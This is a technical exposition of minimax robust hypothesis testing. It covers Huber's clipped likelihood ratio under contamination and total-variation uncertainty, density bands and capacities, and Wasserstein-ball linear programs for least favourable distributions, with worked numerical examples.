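$$(1-\varepsilon)\Big[F_1(L<c'')+\tfrac{1}{c''}F_2(L\ge c'')\Big]=1,\qquad (1-\varepsilon)\big[F_2(L>c')+c'F_1(L\le c')\big]=1.$$

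The left side of the first equation falls as $c''$ grows, and the left side of the second rises with $c'$, so a one-dimensional search solves each of them. Dividing the two densities gives the *clipped likelihood ratio*

$$\frac{p_2^*(x)}{p_1^*(x)}=\max\{c',\min\{c'',L(x)\}\}.$$

This pair is the worst at every threshold. Consider the rule that chooses class 2 when the clipped ratio exceeds $t$. If $c'\le t<c''$, the rule errs on class 1 with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)F_1(L>t)+\varepsilon$, wherever the outliers lie. The distribution $P_1^*$ reaches this bound because all its outliers lie where $L\ge c''$. The same argument works for class 2. For any other $t$, the rule gives every item the same label, so its error probabilities don't depend on the distributions.

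### Two normal classes with 10% contamination

Suppose that class 1 is nominally normal with mean $-1$ and variance 1, class 2 is nominally normal with mean 1 and variance 1, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, by Gökhan Gül, uses the same example. The likelihood ratio is $L(x)=e^{2x}$, and by symmetry $c'=1/c''$. Write $c''=e^{2k}$ and let $\Phi$ be the standard normal distribution function. The first condition becomes

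$$0.9\,\big[\Phi(k+1)+e^{-2k}\,\Phi(1-k)\big]=1,$$

with the solution $k\approx0.689$. The clipping levels are therefore about 0.25 and 3.97. The outliers of class 1 all lie above 0.689, where they resemble ordinary readings from class 2.

Without contamination, the best rule chooses class 2 when $x>0$ and errs with probability 0.159 on each class. With contamination, the worst-case error on each class is $0.9\times0.159+0.1\approx0.243$, so the total error rises from 0.317 to 0.486. Huber's analysis still gives the same rule for classifying an item from one reading, because the likelihood-ratio threshold for total error is 1. This lies between the clipping levels, so the cut-off remains at $x=0$.

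The classifier does change if the best threshold lies outside the clipping levels. Suppose only one item in ten belongs to class 2. The nominal rule then assigns an item to class 2 only if the likelihood ratio is above 9, which means a reading above 1.10, and it mislabels 7.0% of all items when the data are clean. The clipped ratio never exceeds 3.97, so the minimax rule assigns everything to class 1 and mislabels the 10% of items that belong to class 2. Under the worst contamination, the minimax rule's error stays at 10%, while the nominal rule's rises to 16.3%.

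As $\varepsilon$ grows, the clipping levels move towards 1. They meet when the two sets first share a distribution, at

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\mathrm{TV}(F_1,F_2)}{1+\mathrm{TV}(F_1,F_2)}.$$

For the two normals this is about 0.41. Fauß and colleagues call it the breakdown point and stress that it depends on the nominal distributions, not on the choice of classifier. For normals with means $-2$ and 0 and variances 4 and 16, they report a breakdown point of about 28%, which matches the formula.

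### Why clipping matters with several readings

Many items have more than one reading, such as repeated blood samples from one patient. If the readings are independent within each class, the item's likelihood ratio is the product of the ratios of its readings. Huber started from the fact that a single factor close to zero or infinity can outweigh all the others.

In the example, suppose an item of class 2 gives nine readings of 1 and one faulty reading of $-10$. The log-likelihood ratio is $9\times2-20=-2$, so the unclipped rule chooses class 1. After clipping, each reading contributes at most 1.38 in either direction. The total is $9\times1.38-1.38\approx11$, so the rule chooses class 2.

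The unclipped rule checks whether the average reading is positive. If a tenth of the readings are at $-20$, the average for class 2 settles near $0.9\times1-0.1\times20=-1.1$, so the rule becomes almost certain to be wrong as the number of readings grows. The clipped rule replaces each reading by the nearest value between $-0.689$ and $0.689$ before averaging. The clean part of class 2 then averages 0.445, and the outliers can lower the overall average only to $0.9\times0.445-0.1\times0.689\approx0.33$. Because this is still positive, the error tends to zero as the number of readings grows, wherever the outliers lie.

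The same pair is least favourable for every number of readings. Under $P_1^*$, the clipped ratio is at least as likely to exceed any threshold as under any other permitted distribution of class 1, and the product of the ratios for independent readings keeps this ordering. According to Fauß and colleagues, dependence between readings cannot increase the worst-case risk, as long as the distribution of each reading, given the others, stays in the uncertainty set.

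Huber also treated tests that take readings one at a time and stop when the product of clipped ratios leaves an interval. Saha and Ramdas note that Huber did not explain how to choose the interval for a given error probability, and they supply a version that controls the error directly. The clipped ratio has an expected value of 1 under $P_1^*$ and at most 1 under any other contaminated version of class 1. By Ville's inequality, the product of the ratios reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$, however long the test runs. A rule that chooses class 2 once the product reaches 20 therefore mislabels at most 5% of class 1 items, even if an adversary picks each outlier after seeing the earlier readings.

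### Total variation balls

Huber's paper also solves the problem for total variation balls. A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains the contamination set with fraction $\varepsilon$. The ball is strictly larger because it allows probability to be removed from any region, whereas contamination scales the nominal distribution down by the same factor everywhere. With a radius of 0.1, the worst-case error on each of the two normal classes is $0.159+0.1=0.259$.

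The minimax test again clips the likelihood ratio. Let the radii be $r_1$ and $r_2$ and the clipping levels $t_l<t_u$. Where $L>t_u$, the least favourable distribution of class 1 gains $r_1$ and that of class 2 loses $r_2$, and the ratio must end up at $t_u$. Where $L<t_l$, the movement is the other way. This gives the two equations

$$F_2(L>t_u)-r_2=t_u\,[F_1(L>t_u)+r_1],\qquad F_2(L<t_l)+r_2=t_l\,[F_1(L<t_l)-r_1],$$

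which are a rearranged form of those in *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*. Between the levels, the least favourable densities equal the nominal ones. For the two normals with radii of 0.1, the levels are about 0.28 and 3.6. With radii of 0.08875, the paper finds the same levels as for 10% contamination, so the two models lead to the same test. Their worst-case errors still differ slightly, at 0.247 and 0.243 per class.

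Unequal amounts of uncertainty affect the two models differently. If 10% of class 1 and 20% of class 2 may be outliers, the cut-off for a single reading moves from 0 to about 0.06, where the scaled densities $0.9f_1$ and $0.8f_2$ cross. With total variation balls, unequal radii change the clipping levels but not the likelihood ratio between them, so the cut-off stays at 0.

The paper presents its solution for unequal radii as a generalisation of Huber's, but Bednarski (1981) had already derived the clipped form for unequal levels of contamination and total variation in *On Solutions of Minimax Test Problems for Special Capacities*, following work by Helmut Rieder from 1977. Gül adds a derivation of the densities from Lagrange conditions, which doesn't require guessing the solution first. The paper also states, as a side result, that equal radii always give clipping levels whose product is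 1. This is true when the two classes are mirror images, but not always. For the nominal distributions $(0.6,0.3,0.1)$ and $(0.1,0.1,0.8)$ with radii of 0.05, the equations give levels of about 0.27 and 5.

### Density bands

A density band requires $a_k(x)\le p_k(x)\le b_k(x)$ at every point $x$, where the bounds $a_k$ and $b_k$ are given. Contamination is the special case $a_k=(1-\varepsilon)f_k$ with no upper bound. Fauß and colleagues consider bands easier to specify than a nominal distribution and a distance, although a radius is easier to estimate from data.

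Kassam's *Robust hypothesis testing for bounded classes of probability densities* (1981) extended Huber's result to bands. In the form that Fauß and colleagues give, the least favourable densities satisfy

$$p_1^*=\min\{b_1,\max\{c_1p_2^*,a_1\}\},\qquad p_2^*=\min\{b_2,\max\{c_2p_1^*,a_2\}\}.$$

Each density is a multiple of the other, clipped to stay within its band. We can compute them by starting from a guess and updating the two densities in turn. Each update only requires finding the constant that makes the total probability 1.

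Gül works out the shapes that the likelihood ratio can take. In the paper's example, the nominal densities are normal with means $-1$ and 1 and variance 4, and the lower bounds are 0.8 times these densities. With upper bounds of 1.2 times the nominal densities, the ratio is flat over two intervals but not clipped at the ends. For very high readings it equals $\tfrac{0.8}{1.2}L$, which grows without limit. An extreme reading therefore remains decisive, because the band does not allow gross outliers in the tails. With upper bounds of 1.5 times the nominal densities, the two least favourable densities coincide around zero, which produces ties there. With upper bounds of 20 times the nominal densities, the solution is close to Huber's clipped ratio.

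The paper also considers bands with only an upper bound, and describes the clipped solution as new. Bednarski had already covered that case in 1981, as the set of distributions that give no event more than a fixed multiple of its nominal probability.

### Capacities: what these sets have in common

For any uncertainty set, let $v(A)$ be the largest probability that a member of the set gives to the event $A$. The function $v$ is *2-alternating* if

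$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\le v(A)+v(B)\quad\text{for all events }A\text{ and }B.$$

This is a law of diminishing returns. The larger an event already is, the less its worst-case probability rises when a given piece is added. Under contamination, $v(A)=(1-\varepsilon)F(A)+\varepsilon$ for every non-empty event $A$. The outliers add $\varepsilon$ when the event first becomes non-empty and nothing more as it grows.

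Diminishing returns allow one distribution to be the worst for many events at once. If $A_1\subset A_2\subset\dots\subset A_n$, some distribution bounded by $v$ gives all of these events their largest probabilities. The events on which a likelihood ratio test errs are nested in this way, since raising the threshold shrinks the region where the test chooses class 2.

Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, proved a general version of this. Suppose that, for each class, $v$ is 2-alternating and satisfies some continuity conditions, and the uncertainty set contains every distribution $P$ with $P(A)\le v(A)$ for all events $A$. Then a single pair is least favourable for every threshold and every number of readings. They add that the condition is "in a certain sense also necessary". Bednarski (1982) and *The necessity of strongly subadditive capacities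 for Neyman-Pearson minimax tests* (1988) prove such converses.

The original theorem was inspired by contamination but did not cover it on an unbounded feature space. The events $x>1$, $x>2$, $x>3$, … shrink to the empty set, but their worst-case probability never falls below $\varepsilon$ because outliers can lie arbitrarily far out. This violates one of the theorem's continuity conditions. Buja (1986), in *On the Huber-Strassen Theorem*, solved the problem by changing which points count as close. The new topology makes the space compact without changing which events have probabilities, so the theorem applies directly.

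### The pair that minimises every divergence

The same property has an equivalent description as a distance. For a convex function $\varphi$ with $\varphi(1)=0$, the *f-divergence* between two distributions is

$$D_\varphi(P_2\|P_1)=\sum_x p_1(x)\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{p_2(x)}{p_1(x)}\right).$$

The function $\varphi$ is usually written $f$, hence the name "f-divergence". The total variation distance has $\varphi(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence has $\varphi(t)=t\log t$. Fauß and colleagues show that a pair is least favourable in Huber's sense, for every threshold and sample size, exactly when it minimises every f-divergence with a twice differentiable $\varphi$.

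The reason is that every such divergence is a weighted sum of test errors. Let $S_t=\sum_x\min\{t\,p_1(x),p_2(x)\}$ be the smallest weighted error when class 1 errors cost $t$ times as much. Then

$$D_\varphi(P_2\|P_1)=\int_0^\infty\varphi''(t)\,\big(\min\{1,t\}-S_t\big)\,dt.$$

Since $\varphi''$ is never negative, a pair that maximises $S_t$ for every $t$ minimises every divergence. Conversely, if the curvature of $\varphi$ is concentrated near one value of $t$, the divergence depends mainly on the error at that value. Total error depends only on $S_1$, so finding the closest pair in total variation is enough for the threshold $t = 1$ but may give the wrong pair for other thresholds.

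### Sets with no universal pair

Kullback–Leibler balls have no universal pair. Such a ball contains the distributions whose divergence from the nominal one, $\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{f(x)}$, is at most some radius. The distribution in the ball that makes an event most probable has the nominal density multiplied by one constant inside the event and another outside it, since any other change adds to the divergence without moving probability into the event. The ratio of the worst distribution to the nominal one therefore jumps at the test's threshold, so a different threshold needs a different distribution.

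With a nominal mean of $-1$, variance 1 and a radius of 0.1, the largest probability of a reading above 0 is 0.341. The distribution that attains this maximum gives a reading above 1 a probability of only 0.049, while another distribution in the ball gives it 0.116. For a single reading, the randomised minimax rule in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with a Relative Entropy Tolerance* flattens the likelihood ratio near 1 and leaves the extremes unclipped, which is almost the reverse of Huber's solution.

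Sets defined by averages, or *moment classes*, may also have no single least favourable pair that serves every test. Suppose that readings are 0, 1 or 2, that class 2 follows $(0,0.5,0.5)$, and that we know only that class 1 has mean at most 0.5. With equal weights, the least favourable distribution of class 1 is $(0.5,0.5,0)$. If class 1 errors are weighted twice as heavily, it is $(0.625,0.25,0.125)$.

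The evidence on *p-point classes*, which bound the probabilities of a few given regions, is less clear. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* concludes from numerical experiments and a published counterexample that neither moment classes nor p-point classes have universal pairs. This can't be true of every p-point class, because the earlier example with only two feature values, $a$ and $b$, is a p-point class whose least favourable pair is the worst at every threshold. In the experiments, the computed pair varied with a parameter of the objective, but this rules out a universal pair only if each solution is unique. In a p-point class, probability can often move within a region without changing the objective, so there may be many equally good solutions.

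With more than two classes, no single likelihood ratio orders the points, so the regions where a rule errs need not be nested. Fauß and colleagues find that strictly minimax tests for several hypotheses become possible if more observations can be collected as the test proceeds, though these tests are harder to design.

### The link with large samples

When no universal pair exists, a designer with many readings per item can settle for the pair that is worst in the long run. For two known distributions, the error of the best test shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each further reading. This factor is the smallest value over $0<u<1$ of the *affinity*

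$$D_u(P_1,P_2)=\sum_x p_1(x)^{1-u}\,p_2(x)^u.$$

The factor is about 0.61 for the two uncontaminated normals and about 0.84 for Huber's least favourable pair at 10% contamination. Guarding against the outliers therefore takes nearly three times as many readings to reach the same error.

In *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test*, Gül (2026) looks for the pair with the slowest decay by solving $\min_u\max_{P_1,P_2}D_u(P_1,P_2)$. The solutions for Kullback–Leibler balls and a related family of divergences have explicit forms with a few constants that a solver must find. Gül also proves that Dabak and Johnson's earlier test for Kullback–Leibler balls is not minimax in this sense.

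*From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* connects this problem with Huber's. Because $1-D_u$ is an f-divergence, a universal pair maximises $D_u$ for every $u$ and therefore also solves the large-sample problem. If the large-sample solution is unique, it is the only candidate for a universal pair. So if a universal pair exists, a designer can fix $u$ at a convenient value such as 0.5, solve one convex problem, and obtain the pair for every sample size. The large-sample calculation does not by itself prove that a universal pair exists.

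### Nominal distributions made of training points

Everything so far assumes that the designer has nominal densities. If the nominal distributions are instead the empirical distributions of $n_1$ and $n_2$ training examples with no point in common, the likelihood ratio is zero at every class 1 example and infinite at every class 2 example. Xie and colleagues show that Huber's formula then gives a least favourable distribution for class 1 that puts $(1-\varepsilon)/n_1$ on each class 1 example and $\varepsilon/n_2$ on each class 2 example. The distribution for class 2 is the same with the classes swapped.

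With five examples per class and $\varepsilon=0.1$, each least favourable distribution puts probability 0.18 on each of its own class's examples and 0.02 on each of the other class's. The two distributions share mass $2\varepsilon=0.2$ whether the two groups of examples are far apart or thoroughly mixed. The resulting rule repeats the training labels at the training points and, like the rule built on the raw empirical distributions, gives no answer anywhere else. Contamination, total variation and every f-divergence depend only on how much probability two distributions give to the same points, not on how far apart those points are. A useful uncertainty set around a handful of examples has to account for that distance, as Wasserstein balls do.

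## Wasserstein balls around the training data: the convex program and its dual

A Wasserstein ball limits the total of probability times distance moved, so moving a probability of 0.1 over 5 units uses as much of the radius as moving 0.5 over 1 unit. Xie and colleagues put such a ball around the empirical distribution of each class. They show that the search for least favourable distributions then needs only the training points, so it becomes a linear program whose size does not depend on the number of features.

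### The ball and its radius

Let $c(x,x')$ be a distance between feature values, such as the ordinary straight-line distance. A *transport plan* from $Q$ to $P$ is a joint distribution $\gamma$ of a starting point $\hat x$, which follows $Q$, and an end point $x$, which follows $P$. It records how much probability travels from where to where. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the average distance travelled under the cheapest plan:

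$$W(P,Q)=\min_\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c(\hat x,x)].$$

(Distances of order $p$ average the $p$-th power of the distance, which makes long moves relatively dearer.) If $Q_k$ is the empirical distribution of the $n_k$ training examples of class $k$, the uncertainty set is

$$\mathcal{P}_k=\{P:\;W(P,Q_k)\le\theta_k\}.$$

The radius $\theta_k$ is an average distance, in the same units as the features. The ball allows every example in the class to shift by $\theta_k$, or a fraction $\theta_k/D$ of them to move a distance $D$ while the rest stay fixed. So it covers both a small drift of all examples and a few gross outliers, but the further the outliers lie, the fewer it permits.

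The ball also contains continuous distributions and distributions on points absent from the training data. Wang and Xie (2022) point out in *A Data-Driven Approach to Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets* that a Kullback–Leibler ball around an empirical distribution only reweights the training samples, which is too restrictive when there are few of them. At the other extreme, sets defined by averages always include very different distributions that share those averages. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, contrast these sets with balls, which a designer can shrink until only the reference distribution is left. When two groups of examples have no point in common, the total error in this limit is zero, so all of the error below comes from the radii.

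### Why the training points are enough

In principle, the mass may move anywhere, so the search is infinite-dimensional. But the Bayes error is the mass that the two distributions share, so moving mass raises it only if some mass from class 1 and some from class 2 end up at the same point. We only need to determine where they should meet.

Suppose that class 1 has a single example at 0, class 2 has a single example at 10, and we move probability mass $g$ from each class to 4. This uses $4g$ of class 1's radius and $6g$ of class 2's. If we instead put 40% of this mass at 10 and 60% at 0, we move $0.4g$ from class 1 and $0.6g$ from class 2, each over a distance of 10, which again uses $4g$ and $6g$. The classes still share mass $g$, but all the mass is now on training points.

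The same replacement works in any metric space. Let the examples be a distance $d$ apart and the meeting point at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from them. By the triangle inequality, $d\le d_1+d_2$. If a fraction $d_1/(d_1+d_2)$ of the mass meets at the class 2 example and the rest at the class 1 example, the class 1 mass moves an average distance of $\frac{d_1}{d_1+d_2}\,d\le d_1$ and the class 2 mass moves an average of at most $d_2$. With many examples, we split the shared mass at each meeting point into pairs, each with one origin in class 1 and one in class 2, and move each pair in the same way. Leaving unshared mass at its original example saves transport and cannot reduce the overlap.

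Hence some least favourable pair lies entirely on the pooled training points, though pairs with mass elsewhere may also be least favourable, as the meeting point at 4 shows. Xie and colleagues prove the reduction with Lagrange multipliers, which weight each class's transport. All the mass at a meeting point then goes to an example of the class with the larger multiplier. The idea goes back to *Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2018), which used it for a version of the problem with convex surrogate losses.

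### The program and its size

Pool the examples of both classes and number them $x_1,\dots,x_n$, with $n=n_1+n_2$. Let $q_k(i)$ be the empirical probability of $x_i$ in class $k$, which is $1/n_k$ for the class's own examples and zero for the others. The variables are the candidate distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$ and two transport plans, where $\gamma_k(i,j)$ is the probability that class $k$ moves from $x_i$ to $x_j$. The program of Xie and colleagues is

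$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad&\sum_{j=1}^n\min\{p_1(j),\,p_2(j)\}\\
\text{subject to}\quad&\sum_{i,j}\gamma_k(i,j)\,c(x_i,x_j)\le\theta_k,\\
&\sum_j\gamma_k(i,j)=q_k(i),\qquad\sum_i\gamma_k(i,j)=p_k(j),\qquad\gamma_k(i,j)\ge0,
\end{aligned}$$

for $k=1,2$ and all $i$ and $j$. The first constraint keeps the transport within the radius. The next two make each plan start at the empirical distribution and finish at the candidate. Entries $\gamma_k(i,i)$ are mass that stays where it is, at no cost.

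We compute the distances beforehand, so they are constants and every constraint is linear. The only nonlinear part is the minimum in the objective. Replacing it with a shared-mass variable $m(j)$ at each point, as in the general search for the closest pair, gives a linear program.

Written out in full, the program has $2n^2$ transport variables, $2n$ probabilities and $n$ shared masses. Each class's transport plan can only move mass from that class's own examples, which leaves $n_1n+n_2n=n^2$ transport variables. As Gao and colleagues note for their version, the probabilities are sums of transport variables, so we can eliminate them by substitution too. With ten examples per class, 420 variables remain. The size of the program doesn't depend on the number of features, which affects only the time it takes to compute the distances. By contrast, a method that divides the feature space into cells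 would need $10^{100}$ cells for 100 features with ten intervals each.

The number of transport variables grows with the square of the sample size, so 10,000 examples would give 100 million. The program's independence from dimension is only computational, since the radius a designer needs may depend heavily on the number of features.

For two classes there is an even smaller program. Matching a probability $g$ from a class 1 example with the same amount from a class 2 example creates an overlap of $g$ and costs $g$ times their distance. The classes can divide this cost in any proportion by choosing where the mass meets, so the separate radii drop out and only their sum matters. Let $g_{ij}$ be the probability matched between class 1 example $i$ and class 2 example $j$, and $c_{ij}$ their distance. The minimax total error is then the value of

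$$\text{maximise }\sum_{i,j}g_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j g_{ij}\le\tfrac1{n_1},\;\;\sum_i g_{ij}\le\tfrac1{n_2},\;\;\sum_{i,j}g_{ij}\,c_{ij}\le\theta_1+\theta_2,\;\;g_{ij}\ge0.$$

This has $n_1n_2$ variables, or 100 for ten examples per class. The minimax error is the largest amount of probability we can pair up across the two classes while keeping the total distance at most $\theta_1+\theta_2$.

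The two classes therefore don't need separate balls. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025), for example, puts a single ball around the joint distribution of features and labels and forbids any transport that changes a label. If the classes are equally common and this ball has radius $\rho$, the two classes share a transport budget of $2\rho$, split in whatever way makes the error largest. The minimax error is the same as for two separate balls whose radii add up to $2\rho$.

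### More than two classes

Zhu and colleagues extend the program to $M$ classes. Each class gets its own transport plan, with the same constraints as for two classes. The objective is again to minimise $\sum_j\max_m p_m(j)$, which is $M$ minus the total error. Replacing each maximum with a variable that must be at least $p_m(j)$ for every class $m$ gives a linear program. If each plan starts only at its own class's examples, there are still $n^2$ transport variables, so extra classes barely enlarge the program when the total number of examples is fixed.

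Unlike the program for two classes, the one in Zhu and colleagues restricts the uncertainty sets to distributions on the training points from the start, because their classifier reweights those points. By the argument above, this restriction doesn't change the optimal value for two classes. It can for three, because mass from all three classes may meet at a single point outside the training data.

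Suppose each of three classes has one example, the examples are the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and every radius is 0.3. If the mass has to stay on the corners, each class can move 0.3 of its probability to other corners, and the minimax total error is 0.9. But the centre is $1/\sqrt3\approx0.577$ from each corner, so each class can move 0.52 of its probability there. The three distributions then have equal mass at the centre, the sum of the largest probabilities at each point is $3\times0.48+0.52=1.96$, and the total error is 1.04. The program's value of 0.9 is therefore the correct minimax error for distributions on the three examples, but no classifier can achieve it over the full Wasserstein balls. A designer who wants a guarantee over the full balls would have to add other points to the program where the distributions could overlap, such as the centre in this example.

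### One price per class

As in the general case, the dual of the program yields the classifier. For Wasserstein balls it also yields a price of transport for each class. Fix a rule $\pi$ and consider class 1, whose error at a point $x$ is $1-\pi(x)$. Let $\lambda\ge0$ be a price per unit of transport, that is, per unit of probability moved over one unit of distance. Any distribution $P$ in the ball has a plan $\gamma$ whose average distance is at most $\theta_1$, so

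$$\mathbb{E}_P[1-\pi(x)]\;\le\;\lambda\theta_1+\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[1-\pi(x)-\lambda c(\hat x,x)\big]\;\le\;\lambda\theta_1+\frac1{n_1}\sum_{i}\max_x\big\{1-\pi(x)-\lambda c(x_i,x)\big\},$$

where the sum runs over the class 1 examples. The last expression no longer contains $P$. Each example independently chooses the destination with the highest error net of transport charges, and the term $\lambda\theta_1$ pays for the transport that the ball allows.

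This is weak duality, and every $\lambda$ gives a valid bound. Strong duality says that the best $\lambda$ gives exactly the worst-case error. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) proves it by treating the worst-case loss as a function of the radius. This function never decreases, and it is concave because the transport cost of a mixture of two distributions is at most the corresponding average of their transport costs. At any positive radius, a concave function equals the lowest of the lines that lie above it. Each $\lambda$ gives the lowest such line with slope $\lambda$, so minimising over $\lambda$ recovers the function. The optimal $\lambda$ is therefore the slope of the curve of worst-case error against radius.

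*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) describes the dual as reducing an optimisation over infinitely many dimensions to one over a single number, provided that we can compute the inner maxima. However, the dual formula may not hold at radius zero. Zhang and colleagues give an example that amounts to a classifier that has memorised its training data in an extreme way, since it is right at the only training point, 0, and wrong everywhere else. Its worst-case error is 0 at radius zero and 1 at every positive radius, however small.

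The calculation is even simpler if the rule is deterministic. Every example that the rule gets right has some distance to the nearest place where the rule gets that class wrong. In the worst case, the examples with the shortest distances move first, until the radius is used up, and only part of the last one's probability moves. Le and colleagues credit this description to Ho-Nguyen and Wright, who recognised it as a fractional knapsack problem, in which we fill a limited capacity by taking the goods with the best ratio of value to weight first. These distances can be very difficult to find for a neural network, but we can read them off on a finite list of training points.

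Now minimise over the rule as well. Write $\pi_j$ for $\pi(x_j)$ and $\lambda_k$ for the price of class $k$. Restricted to the training points, the minimax problem is

$$\min_{\substack{0\le\pi_j\le1\\ \lambda_1,\lambda_2\ge0}}\;\lambda_1\theta_1+\lambda_2\theta_2+\frac1{n_1}\sum_{i\text{ in class }1}\max_j\{1-\pi_j-\lambda_1c(x_i,x_j)\}+\frac1{n_2}\sum_{i\text{ in class }2}\max_j\{\pi_j-\lambda_2c(x_i,x_j)\}.$$

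(The theorem of Xie and colleagues takes both sums over all $n$ points, but their proof correctly takes each sum over its own class's examples.) Replacing the maxima with one extra variable per example turns the problem into a linear program with $2n+2$ variables and $n^2$ inequalities. This program is the dual of the one for the least favourable pair, so most solvers return the distributions, the rule and the two Lagrange multipliers together.

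Zhu and colleagues observe that neither optimal multiplier $\lambda_k$ exceeds $1/\theta_k$. If one did, the term $\lambda_k\theta_k$ alone would be more than 1, but an error probability can't exceed 1.

### Ordinary error plus a penalty for steepness

The dual has a simpler form in terms of how quickly the rule changes from point to point. The *Lipschitz constant* of a rule on the training points is its steepest change per unit of distance,

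$$\mathrm{Lip}(\pi)=\max_{i\ne j}\frac{|\pi_i-\pi_j|}{c(x_i,x_j)}.$$

When the dual multiplier equals the Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(\pi)$, moving mass from $x_i$ to $x_j$ raises the error by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(\pi)\,c(x_i,x_j)$, which is the transport penalty for that move, so each inner maximum is the error at $x_i$. The worst-case error of any rule $\pi$ is therefore at most its error on the training data plus $(\theta_1+\theta_2)\,\mathrm{Lip}(\pi)$.

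For the best rule, this bound is exact:

$$\text{minimax total error}=\min_\pi\Big\{R(\pi;Q_1,Q_2)+(\theta_1+\theta_2)\,\mathrm{Lip}(\pi)\Big\}.$$

The proof takes an optimal rule and smooths it at no cost. Suppose that $\lambda_1\le\lambda_2$ (the other case is the mirror image), and replace $\pi_i$ by

$$\tilde\pi_i=\min_j\{\pi_j+\lambda_1c(x_i,x_j)\}.$$

This is the largest function below $\pi$ whose Lipschitz constant is at most $\lambda_1$. The class 1 part of the dual does not change, because $1-\tilde\pi_i$ equals the original inner maximum. The class 2 part cannot grow, because $\tilde\pi$ is nowhere larger than $\pi$. Since $\tilde\pi$ has Lipschitz constant at most $\lambda_1$, we can lower $\lambda_2$ to $\lambda_1$ and leaving every point in place still attains the inner maximum. The dual objective is then the ordinary error of $\tilde\pi$ plus $(\theta_1+\theta_2)\lambda_1$,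 which is at least the right-hand side of the formula.

The two classes therefore have the same dual multiplier, and again only the sum of the radii matters. The equality holds at the minimum but need not hold for other rules. For example, a very steep rule can have a penalty well above 2, although its true worst-case total error cannot exceed 2.

Similar results were already known for convex losses. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), training with the hinge loss of support vector machines, or another common convex loss, against a Wasserstein ball amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the classifier's coefficients, weighted by the ball's radius. A designer who sets the weight of this penalty is therefore in effect choosing a Wasserstein radius. Zhu and colleagues find it surprising that the count of errors behaves in the same way,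 since it does not meet the conditions of the earlier theorems.

The formula also settles when the data become useless. It equals

$$1-\max_\pi\big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q_1}[\pi]-\mathbb{E}_{Q_2}[\pi]-(\theta_1+\theta_2)\,\mathrm{Lip}(\pi)\big\}.$$

The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the largest gap between the averages $\mathbb{E}_{Q_1}[f]$ and $\mathbb{E}_{Q_2}[f]$ over all functions $f$ with Lipschitz constant at most 1. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) gives this form, along with a variant, the flat norm, that also limits the size of $f$, much as a rule must stay between 0 and 1. The maximum in the formula is therefore zero, and the minimax error is 1, exactly when $\theta_1+\theta_2\ge W(Q_1,Q_2)$. In that case, some mixture of the two empirical distributions lies in both balls.

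Zhu and colleagues state the equivalence for any number of classes, with the penalty $\sum_m\theta_m\mathrm{Lip}(\pi_m)$, where $\pi_m$ is the probability of choosing class $m$. The penalised error is always an upper bound, but with three classes it can be too high. Their proof assumes that, at every training point, the classes the rule may choose keep some mass under the least favourable distributions, but these distributions can leave a training point with no mass.

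A small example shows the gap. Three sites lie at $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, so the sites are 2 apart and each is 1 from the origin. Each class has its own site and five training examples, one at the origin and two at each of the other two sites. All the radii are 0.4. In the worst case, each class moves its mass of 0.2 from the origin to its own site and uses the rest of its radius to move another 0.1 there from the other two sites. This leaves the origin empty and each site with probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, so the total error is $3-1.05=1.95$. One rule achieves this error by tossing a fair coin at each site between the two classes with training examples there, and choosing among all three with equal probability at the origin. But that rule changes too quickly near the origin for the penalised formula, whose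 smallest value is 2.00, the same as for blind guessing.

### Three training points worked in full

Xie and colleagues illustrate their theorem with one example of class 1, at $-2$, and two examples of class 2, at 1 and 3. Both Wasserstein balls have radius 1. The distances are 3 from $-2$ to 1, 5 from $-2$ to 3, and 2 from 1 to 3. The table gives the empirical distributions, the pair they publish, a pair with exact fractions, and the minimax rule.

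| | $-2$ | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical, class 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Empirical, class 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Published pair, class 1 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Published pair, class 2 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Exact pair, class 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Exact pair, class 2 | 4/15 | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| Minimax rule, probability of class 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The published pair shares a mass of $0.29+0.28+0.03=0.60$. In the exact pair, class 1 moves 1/3 of its probability from $-2$ to 1, a probability-weighted distance of $\tfrac13\times3=1$. Class 2 moves 1/6 from 1 to $-2$ and 1/10 from 3 to $-2$, for a total of $\tfrac16\times3+\tfrac1{10}\times5=1$. Both classes use their full radius, and the shared mass is also $\tfrac4{15}+\tfrac13+0=0.60$.

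To prove that no pair does better, it is enough to find a rule whose worst-case error is also 0.60. Take the rule in the last row, with both prices equal to 0.2. For class 1, the dual formula gives

$$0.2\times1+\max\{0,\;\;0.6-0.2\times3,\;\;1-0.2\times5\}=0.2+0=0.2.$$

The three entries are the options of staying at $-2$, moving to 1 and moving to 3. All three are worth exactly zero after transport charges. For class 2, whose two examples have weight one half each, it gives

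$$0.2\times1+\tfrac12\max\{1-0.2\times3,\;\;0.4,\;\;0-0.2\times2\}+\tfrac12\max\{1-0.2\times5,\;\;0.4-0.2\times2,\;\;0\}=0.2+0.2+0=0.4.$$

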